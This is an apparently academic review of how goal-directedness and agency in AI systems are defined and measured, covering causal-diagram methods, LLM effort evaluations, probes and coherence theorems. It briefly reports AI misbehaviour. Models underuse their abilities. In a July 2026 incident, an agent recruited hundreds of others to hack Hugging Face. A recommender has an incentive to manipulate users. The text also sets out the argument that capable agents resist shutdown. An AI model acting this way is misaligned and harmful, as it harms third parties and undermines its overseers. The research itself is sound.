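Adjusting β also stops the score from depending on the utility function's units, which are arbitrary. If β were always 1, a mouse that never missed the cheese would score as more goal-directed when the observer wrote its utilities as +2 and −2 than as +1 and −1. With an adjustable β, doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged.

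When a system makes several decisions, the scores add up, and the value of an action includes what the system can expect to gain later. A system that makes ten choices between two actions can score up to 10 bits. A high score may therefore reflect a long task as much as strong goal-directedness, and scores from different environments are hard to compare.

### The mouse that avoids cheese

In the lower rows of the table, a mouse that never goes to the cheese scores, oddly, as high as one that always does. This happens because β can be negative, and a negative β describes a policy that tries to do badly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They also mention the alternative of putting a minus sign in front of the score of any policy that does worse than random.

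The thermostats in the toy room show how much the sign matters. Suppose an action is good if it makes the room comfortable at the next step. The working thermostat alternates between a cold room, where the goal predicts its action perfectly, and a comfortable one, where neither action is good and the goal predicts nothing. It averages half a bit per step. The broken thermostat keeps heating a room that is already hot, as it would if its goal were to avoid comfort. Without the minus sign, it scores one bit per step, twice as much as the working thermostat, but with the minus sign it scores −1.

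The measure handles the worst flaw in the toy definition of agency better. Under that definition, every device passed if every state scored zero. When all actions have the same expected utility, every policy in the set is a uniform guess whatever the value of β, so every device scores zero on the measure. The all-zero rule was flawed because a goal that any behaviour would satisfy can't help predict behaviour.

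### When nobody knows the goal

An observer who doesn't know what goal a system might have can try many utility functions and keep the highest score. The observer must first choose which variables the utility function may depend on. If it may depend on the system's own actions, then any system without randomness gets the maximum score, because the observer can always credit it with the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

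If the mouse's utility function depends only on the cheese, the mouse can want the cheese, want to avoid it or be indifferent to it. In larger problems, a neural network can represent the utility function, and a computer can adjust the network and β together to improve the predictions. The search may miss the best function, so the result is only a lower bound on how well that function predicts behaviour.

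They tested both versions on a 4 by 10 grid. An agent had to get from one top corner to the other without stepping on the cliff squares between them, while a wind blew it towards the cliff 30% of the time. The optimal policy scored 37.8 (in natural logarithms) for the true reward with one goal square, and 18.9 with four. More policies can succeed at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal.

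With four goal squares, the best utility function the search found scored about 35, much higher than the true reward did. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like an agent whose only goals were those squares. With one goal square, however, the best function the search found scored 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8.

### Five awkward cases

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Most of the cases it discusses are variations on the mouse example.

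MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. If all policies have the same expected utility, only the uniform guess is left in the set, and it can't improve on itself. The definition was later criticised as too permissive on the opposite assumption, that any agent would be goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. The criticism rests on a case where there is no cheese, so every route is equally good and a mouse that wanders at random does as well as a mouse can.

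Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true, but only in the sense that none of them is goal-directed towards it at all. The more serious limitation is that a hungry mouse searching an empty maze also scores zero, so the measure can't distinguish it from a mouse that doesn't care about cheese unless there is cheese in the maze. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than evidence that there isn't one.

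A stone can't move, so it has only one available action, and its random behaviour is again the same as its optimal behaviour. The formalism handles this easily because a uniform guess predicts the stone perfectly and no goal can do better. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the same proposition may cover this case.

When a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The mouse's choice still changes its path, so Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the proposition applies. Read literally, it may not, since it concerns goals that the system's decisions have no causal influence on. But the proof only needs every policy to have the same expected utility. This is true if utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, so the score is still zero. An observer who also gave the mouse credit for falling in sooner might get a different score, but would be measuring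 a different goal.

It is harder to say exactly what a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar might want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese or just relief from hunger. It might want to eat now or to secure the food for later. An experiment can separate some of these. If the mouse has cheddar on one side and brie on the other, and always takes the cheddar, then the goal of getting cheese scores zero and the goal of getting cheddar scores 1 bit. But the mouse might like yellow food. Ruling that out takes another experiment, and each experiment leaves other possible goals open.

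The scores can't always show whether a system pursues an outcome for its own sake or as a means to another, however long the observer watches. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. If the mouse can relieve its hunger only by getting the cheese, it will score at least as high for cheese as for relief from hunger, even if relief is all it cares about. The researchers see this as an advantage, because an observer can find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the later outcome.

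In the last example, two mice choose at the same time while each observes the other's choice. Each decision is then a cause of the other, and the measure can't be applied because its causal diagrams don't allow loops. This problem comes partly from how the example is set up. If each mouse sees only the other's previous step, the loop disappears, and an observer who knows how one mouse behaves can treat it as part of the other's environment.

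But a mouse might also bluff by walking away from the cheese. To predict what the second mouse will do, the observer then needs a model of what it believes about the first, and perhaps of what it thinks the first believes about it. Game theorists have methods for such problems, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is their strongest example, because real AI systems interact with people and with one another, and the formalism may need too much computation to cover such cases.

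### What a good fit is evidence of

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the score indicates only "the fit between a formal model and the system it is modeling". The cliff experiment supports this conclusion. A policy that pursued the true reward, usually taking the best action but acting at random a tenth of the time, scored only 2.4 for that reward, while the search found another utility function that scored 26.1. This is probably because the model's maximum entropy policies make mistakes less often when those mistakes would lose more reward, whereas this policy was as likely to act at random at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else.

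The score also depends on where the system spends its time. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two policies differing only in their first step may go to different parts of the grid and receive very different scores.

The measurement can be objective even though it depends on the choice of variables, utility function and environment. Two people who agree on these will calculate the same score for the mouse, just as two people who agree on a frame of reference will measure the same speed. This is compatible with Abel and colleagues' claim that agency depends on the frame of reference.

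Some goals also fit a system's behaviour better than others. Whether "it wants the cheese" predicts where the mouse will go after somebody moves the cheese is a fact about the mouse. Someone who shares Dennett's view that having a goal is just being predictable in this way can accept that the score measures fit without giving up that view. The criticism does apply to people who take a high score as proof of something further inside the system.

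Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. Researchers could then look for features such as persistence without attributing mental states to anything. But they would still have to specify what an agent is persisting in, which again raises the question of whether its goal is cheddar or cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard would still accept the existing measures as practical tools if researchers stated the assumptions behind them and used them only in suitable settings.

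### Effort and ability in language models

A clumsy system can be as goal-directed as a skilful one. For example, a mouse might always follow its nose but have such a poor sense of smell that it can tell where the cheese is only 60% of the time. If the observer records only where the cheese is and where the mouse goes, the mouse scores 0.03 bits. If the observer can also record what the mouse smells, the goal predicts every move and the mouse scores 1 bit. It is much less clear what corresponds to the smell in a language model.

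Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, dealt with this by measuring ability separately. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if that isn't very well, and 0 if it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model measures blocks well enough to average 17 cm, and its towers actually average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. The poor-nosed mouse scores 1, since it gets all the cheese that its nose allows.

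This approach doesn't fully handle the stone and the black hole, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest it might. Nothing the stone could do would beat random behaviour, so the formula divides zero by zero.

The difficulty is finding out what a model could do if it used its abilities fully. Everitt and colleagues broke each task into parts and tested the model on each part separately. The blocks in their simulated world were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. They first asked the model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. Then, to find out what the model could have achieved, they simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks it thought were tallest.

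They used four tasks:

- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: build those two towers, although 20% of actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt the work.
- Combined: build the two equal towers without being told the heights.

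The experiments, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model ran 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks. The experiments excluded reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies.

Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they still seemed to fall somewhat short on the information-gathering and combined tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

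GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o show why a model's ability and its use of that ability need to be measured separately. Both were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. Their goal-directedness on that task was therefore lower.

Long conversations might have made the models worse at everything, which would look like a lack of effort. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so conversation length isn't the main explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it did not reach the level its abilities allowed.

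The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Their order was also similar in a test where a tower of blocks fell and the model could rebuild it or give up. This is some evidence that the score measures a lasting property of a model, although all the tests involved blocks and newer models may behave differently.

If a model also takes shortcuts on the subtasks, the method would underestimate its abilities and so overestimate its goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones, which is plausible but hard to check.

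They also measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Developers may have trained a model to finish quickly, so one that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal very effectively. Some of the most worrying goals don't come from the user. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and they adopted it. A test that compares behaviour with the user's instructions could show that such agents were doing the wrong thing, but not how determined they were to do it.

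### Looking for goals inside a model

Researchers can also look for goals in a network's internal activity. For example, they can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from the numbers the network computes as it works. The result still depends on the researchers' assumptions, even though this method seems to avoid guessing at goals from behaviour. They have to decide what to look for and provide labelled examples.

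Rajcic and Søgaard add two objections. Different systems may represent the same goal in different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow may contain no representation of cheese.

They supported the first objection with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is good evidence against a universal code for goals readable from any network's weights. It is much weaker evidence against the probes most researchers use, which read the activity of one particular network.

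Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used behaviour and probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The model saw a text map of a maze and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a habit such as moving right.

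When the maze contained a key that the model needed to open a door, the model reached the goal every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys lead to progress in games. An observer who considered only the goal in the instructions would have treated those moves as random errors.

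They then trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. It identified around 70% of the squares correctly, and on average it placed the goal within two squares of its true position. This let them judge the model's moves by its apparent beliefs, much like judging the poor-nosed mouse by what it smelled. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct in the reconstructed one.

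That suggests that many of the mistakes came from the model's imprecise representation of the maze rather than from the lack of a goal. Overall, though, the real maze predicted the model's behaviour better, with about 87% of its moves correct there and 82.5% correct in the reconstructed maze. The researchers attribute this to forcing the probe to pick a single position for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstruction did better than the real maze, though more candidates also make it easier to find one that fits.

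Another probe tested for plans by predicting the next move from the model's activity just before it acted. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. A probe using activity from before the model started reasoning predicted the next five moves in the right order 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model's activity contains some information about later moves, but not much.

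A probe can also find information that a model never uses. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze with the goal or starting position in a different place. If the model used what the probes had found, its moves should have changed. Replacing a single layer's activity where the probes had read it had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, whether they did this where the model processed the map or just before it produced a move.

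## Defining an agent by how it responds when the world changes

A system's ordinary behaviour doesn't always show why it behaves that way. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that wants cheese makes the same moves as a mouse that turns right out of habit. Moving the cheese to the left makes the two mice behave differently, as long as the one that wants cheese can find out that the cheese has moved.

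*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this test to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues see this as an advantage over the method that compares agent and device descriptions, which considers only what a system actually does and so could mistake the rock for an agent.

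### Finding the agent in a diagram

The definition depends on the idea of an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Seeing smoke makes it more likely that there is a fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine does not. Researchers write the probability of fire when smoke is seen as P(fire | smoke), and the probability when smoke is made as P(fire | do(smoke)).

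A causal influence diagram uses the same idea to represent a decision. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for utilities and circles for everything else. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The diagram has arrows from the mouse's choice to its position and from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

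Researchers usually decide in advance which node is the decision. To discover it by experiment, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism variable, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is p, the mechanism for getting the cheese is q, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's own rule for choosing. Moving the mouse to the left square by hand intervenes on its position in one trial, whereas changing p affects every trial, so the mouse can learn about the change and respond.

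The procedure then goes as follows.

1. Change one mechanism at a time and see which others respond. A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If q drops to 0.1, this falls to 0.3 and the mouse starts going left. It also switches if p drops to 0.25, because it then usually slips the wrong way. The mouse's rule therefore responds to both p and q.
2. Find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up, the mouse stops responding to p. Its position was only a means to the cheese. In this diagram the cheese leads to nothing else, so it can't be a means to anything.
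3. Check that the mouse responds because of what its choice leads to. If someone puts it on a random square whatever it chooses, it stops responding to q.
4. Label the choice as the decision, the cheese as the utility and the position as an ordinary variable.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the correct diagram under five assumptions. Two are demanding: every agent makes the best possible choice after every change, and the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. Few systems outside a simulation come close to meeting them. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may label other things as decisions too. It can also miscount agents, for example by treating a person and a robot assistant who share the same utility as one agent.

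Ryan Carey, commenting on a forum post by zac_kenton (2022) about the paper, observed that the definition works well when the variables are already neatly divided into ordinary ones and mechanisms. Making that division isn't always easy. A mouse's habits are a mechanism because they determine its choices, but yesterday's trials also changed those habits.

The procedure has at least helped researchers find a mistake. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, and other researchers had proposed a safer recommender system, rewarded for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Their diagram seemed to show that the system had no incentive to change those opinions. But suppose developers build the model from past clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting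 to how it influences people, which by this definition is a sign that it influences them on purpose. Adding mechanism variables revealed that the original diagram was ambiguous about where the predictions came from.

### A thermostat wired to an air conditioner

Levine applies a similar test to a thermostat by wiring it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat calls for heat, which turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. A device that adapted would reverse its rule, but the thermostat keeps calling for heat, so it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

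But if its designers had known about the air conditioner, they would have wired the switch the other way round. The thermostat and its design process do adapt when taken together, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Discovering Agents* objected that a "learnt policy" is only a description of behaviour, or a physical copy of one, and that the candidate for agency should be the object that follows the policy.

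Including the design process makes it very easy for a system to qualify as an agent. A hammer would have had a different shape if nails worked differently, so a hammer and its designers together form an agent, but we learn about the designers from this and hardly anything about the hammer. Including the training process is more informative for reinforcement learning, because training can adapt to a change that no designer has noticed.

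A policy with fixed parameters can also respond to new information. For example, if a language model reads in its instructions that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it can choose a different command. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2025) calls this contextual adaptation and treats it as the lowest of three levels. A robotic gripper that revises its policy after failed grasps is on the second level, and people, who can abandon a whole strategy and rethink, are on the third.

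Miehling and colleagues base their definition on Kenton and colleagues' but make agency a matter of degree. They also require that a system have a model of how its actions lead to outcomes, besides acting towards an objective and adapting. Their example of a thermostat fails because it has no such model and doesn't adapt. These may not be two separate failures, since a system may need a model to adapt successfully to enough different changes.

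### Why robust agents need a model of the world

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of that claim. The agent has a known utility function and makes one decision after observing some of the variables in its environment. An experimenter can fix any variable at some value, shift it, flip it, hide it from the agent, or choose among such interventions at random. The agent is told which intervention is in force but gets no chance to practise. Its regret is the difference between the best policy's expected utility and its own.

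The theorem's two main assumptions are that the agent's decision does not change the environmental variables its utility depends on, and that no single policy is best in every version of the environment. If the agent then responds perfectly to every intervention, its policies determine the complete causal diagram, with all the probabilities, for every variable that influences its utility, including variables the agent never observes. If its regret is at most δ, the policies determine an approximate model. The errors in the probabilities are no larger than a bound γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. Weak causal links may be missing from the approximate model.

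This is true for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as a variable that changes the spread of the results but not their average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

Levine illustrates the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments. The following version uses invented numbers. A disease has two forms, and the agent can't see which one a patient has. The first form affects 25% of patients. Treatment A cures 90% of patients with the first form and none with the second. Treatment B cures 60% of patients with the second form and none with the first. The agent scores 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. The experimenter works in a simulation and knows none of these percentages.

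1. The experimenter gives each patient the first form with probability α, and tells the agent what α is. Treatment A now cures with probability 0.9α and treatment B with probability 0.6(1 − α). These are equal when α = 0.4, so the agent switches treatments there. From the switch alone, the experimenter can work out that B is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, as effective as A.
2. The experimenter gives everyone the second form, and makes A cure with probability β whatever the form. The agent switches from B to A when β passes 0.6. B therefore cures 60% of its patients, and A must cure 90%.
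3. The experimenter restores A, gives the first form to a random 20% of patients, and leaves the rest alone. This turns out to be the point at which the agent switches. Since it switches when 40% of patients have the first form, 0.2 + 0.8h = 0.4, where h is the natural share. So h = 0.25.

The agent never stated these percentages, but if its estimates had been wrong, it would have switched in the wrong places and cured fewer people. Close to a switch, a small mistake makes little difference to the number cured, so an agent with some regret can switch slightly too early or too late, which leaves some error in the experimenter's estimates. In the first experiment, an agent with a regret of up to 0.03 could switch anywhere between α = 0.38 and α = 0.42, and the experimenter would put B's effectiveness at between 61% and 72% of A's. Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this method, one probability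 at a time, until it has recovered the whole model.

The assumption about the decision rules out most of reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions change the environment it has to act in next. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Everitt and Abel show that any such agent that succeeds well enough at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. As they point out, planning finds a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a model. Their method finds the model from the policy and the goal.

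Levine gives an error bound of O(1/√n) for each probability recovered from the policy, where n is the number of sub-goals chained together in a goal. The error therefore shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √n, even for agents that usually fail.

Another example shows where the square root comes from. Pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7. An agent must bet that the door will open either at most r times in n presses or more than r times, and the experimenter repeats this for different values of r. With 100 presses, a perfect agent changes its bet when r is about 70. An imperfect one may change too early or too late, but only where both bets have a reasonable chance of winning. Even an agent that wins only a tenth as often as it could can't choose a bet with a 1% chance of winning over one with a 99% chance. The number of openings has a standard deviation of √(100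 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6, so the agent's mistake will be a few percentage points. With 10,000 presses, the standard deviation is about 46, or less than half a percentage point.

A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to settings with hidden information and randomness.

### What the theorems leave open

An agent could meet the conditions of these theorems using only an enormous lookup table. In the treatment example, the table would list the best treatment for every experiment the experimenter might run. The experimenter could work out the causal model from the agent's answers, but the agent itself would contain no causal diagram. The theorems show that a competent policy contains the information in a causal model. Levine stresses that they don't establish how, or even whether, the agent represents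 that model internally.

Richens and Everitt once use the exact phrase "informationally equivalent", but more often they say that the agent "must have learned" a causal model, which readers could easily take as a claim about the agent's internal structure. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that the term "world model" is ambiguous and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. In that sense, the theorems establish that robust agents contain world models.

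Researchers often misread a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby as proof that every good controller of a system must have a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial.

Finding a model inside a network requires experiments on the network. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment on a small language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity. When they altered it, the model's predictions changed to fit the new board, even for positions unlike any in its training. This is much better evidence of an internal model than any theorem about behaviour could be, though it concerns one network and one simple game.

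Both theorems also take the agent's goal as given. The doctor who switches treatments at α = 0.4 might think that B is two-thirds as effective as A and value all cures equally. Or the doctor might think the treatments are equally effective, but value a cure by B only two-thirds as much because of its side effects. The first experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities. More experiments would help only if the experimenter could assume something about what the doctor values because, as Levine notes, it is impossible even in principle to recover both the goal and the model from behaviour alone. An alignment researcher who doesn't know an AI's goal therefore can't simply use the theorems to find its model of the world.

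The 2024 theorem requires the agent to be robust to interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a narrower range of interventions would still reveal part of a model, which seems likely, but they did not prove it. Their method also needs unlimited, exact access to the policy. With a real system, each experiment would reveal only a single action, and Levine lists how many experiments that would take as an open problem.

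### Does agency depend on who is looking?

The experimenter in these theorems chooses which variables to intervene on, and the recovered model is expressed in those variables. Kenton and colleagues show that their own verdicts about which variables are decisions and which are utilities similarly depend on what the modeller includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. When the diagram includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out only the readings.

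This fits Abel and colleagues' broader claim that agency depends on a reference frame. The broken thermostat illustrated their point about goals, and they make a similar one about each of their other three conditions.

- Boundary: the physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, a learning program might include its whole neural network or only the last few layers, with the earlier ones belonging to the environment.
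- Source of action: whether a system originates its own actions depends on which causal variables are in the model. Here they rely on Kenton and colleagues.
- Adaptation: a policy that gives different actions for different observations is adaptive if any change in output counts. It is not adaptive if only a change in the policy itself counts, because the same observation always leads to the same action.

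The last choice explains the difficulty with the language model that reads about the dangerous command. The model's behaviour adapts, but the function from its full input to its actions stays the same.

Abel and colleagues leave an exact definition of a reference frame, and a proof, to later work. For two of the four conditions, they claim only that the frame changes the status of *some* or *many* systems. Neither claim rules out systems that get the same verdict in every reasonable frame. If a rock fell into a pipe by accident, adding variables to the model won't make the rock adapt to a wider pipe. If a plumber picked the rock to fit, a model that includes the plumber will show adaptation. The verdict in the second case depends on the frame, but it still reflects a fact about how the rock got there.

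Verdicts can also differ between frames in ways that are predictable to someone who knows what a model leaves out. Kenton and colleagues note that if a model omits the real utility, its immediate causes are labelled as utilities instead, and if it omits the real decision, the decision's immediate effects are labelled as decisions.

A frame can also be wrong for a purpose. In a common reinforcement learning design, one part of the program, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, takes the action the critic recommends. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents here, since the critic aims for accurate predictions and the actor aims for actions the critic rates highly. A coarser diagram that shows a single agent pursuing reward is also correct. But a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system isn't trying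 to influence its reward.

Frame-dependence therefore doesn't defeat the causal definition, but anyone who uses the definition must also argue that the chosen boundary and variables suit the question. That argument is a bridging premise, and it has to be at least partly informal because it concerns what somebody wants to know. Suppose a regulator asks whether a trading system already in use will find a way round a new limit. The regulator should draw the boundary around the system as it runs, including any memory it keeps. If the regulator instead asks what the company's next system will do about the limit, the boundary should include the training process, and probably the company as well.

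## Whether coherence theorems show that capable agents maximise utility

Richens and Everitt's theorems assume that an agent has a utility function. Many AI safety researchers have thought that much older coherence theorems explain why any capable agent would have one, or at least behave as if it did. Both sides of the dispute accept the proofs of these older theorems but disagree about whether they imply anything about AI systems.

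### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the central result in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y. If Y ≽ X as well, the agent is indifferent between them. Otherwise, it strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

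The theorem has four axioms.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: preferences carry over from one comparison to the next. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z.
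- Continuity: nothing is so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ Y(o) u(o),

where X(o) is the probability that lottery X gives to outcome o.

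The householder with the two boilers used utilities of 10, 6 and 0 to choose, whereas the theorem derives utilities from choices. Suppose we set a comfortable evening at 10 and a freezing one at 0, then ask the householder to choose between a chilly evening for certain and a gamble between the other two. If the householder is indifferent when the gamble has a 0.6 chance of comfort, a chilly evening must have a utility of 6. The axioms guarantee that such a probability exists, and that the utilities we find this way predict every other choice between lotteries. As Levine notes, the utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point, so 30, 22 and 10 would predict the same choices.

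The theorem shows only that someone with these preferences chooses as if maximising expected utility, so the householder doesn't have to calculate anything. It doesn't show whether any real agent satisfies the axioms.

### Money pumps

The usual reason for expecting an agent to satisfy the coherence axioms is that it would otherwise lose money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 for each improvement. It starts with A and 10 in cash. It pays 1 to swap A for C, 1 to swap C for B, and 1 to swap B for A. It now has A again but only 7 in cash, and it would accept the same trades again. A cycle of trades like this is called a money pump.

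In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes how a sensible person could come to have such preferences. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three.

An agent that knows which offers are coming can escape the simple pump. It can see that if it accepts B it will go on to pay for A, so it stops at C. But Gustafsson describes another pump that works on agents with foresight. The agent again starts with A. It can pay 1 at once to keep A and end the matter. If it refuses, someone offers it B for A, and if it refuses that too, someone offers it C for A. The agent reasons backwards:

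1. At the last offer, it would take C, because it prefers C to A.
2. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B.
3. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between paying 1 for A and ending up with B, so it pays.

The agent could have kept A without paying anything by refusing every offer. If its preferences stay the same as it gets poorer, a longer series of offers can cost it over a million dollars.

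Gustafsson argues that there are successful money pumps against agents who violate completeness, transitivity or independence. Against agents who violate continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. That may be a bad bargain, but the agent does get a small reduction in risk for its money.

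### The argument about AI

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro seems to have been the first to apply this idea to AI, in 2007. The argument usually goes like this:

1. An agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy in some way the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't choose dominated strategies.
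3. So they will be representable as maximising expected utility.

People often go on to infer that such systems will pursue goals, acquire resources and resist being switched off.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is the best-known informal defence. It argues that someone who prefers one city to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Yudkowsky accepts that avoiding such waste doesn't determine what to want, since any of at least six consistent rankings of pizza toppings would avoid it. But he regards circular preferences as one instance of "a large family of coherence theorems" that all point towards expected utility.

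Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems in this family and found that none of them amounts to the first premise.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences that satisfy four axioms match expected utility | Any link to losses |
| Savage | Much the same, with the probabilities also derived from preferences | Any link to losses |
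| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Preferences and losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief that break the rules of probability expose an agent to a sure loss | Preferences |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | A reason to expect complete, transitive preferences, which it assumes |

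Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain. That person would pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost £1.20 and always pay £1, so the person is certain to lose 20p. This is a good reason to make one's probabilities add up to 100%, but it doesn't show that anyone should maximise expected utility.

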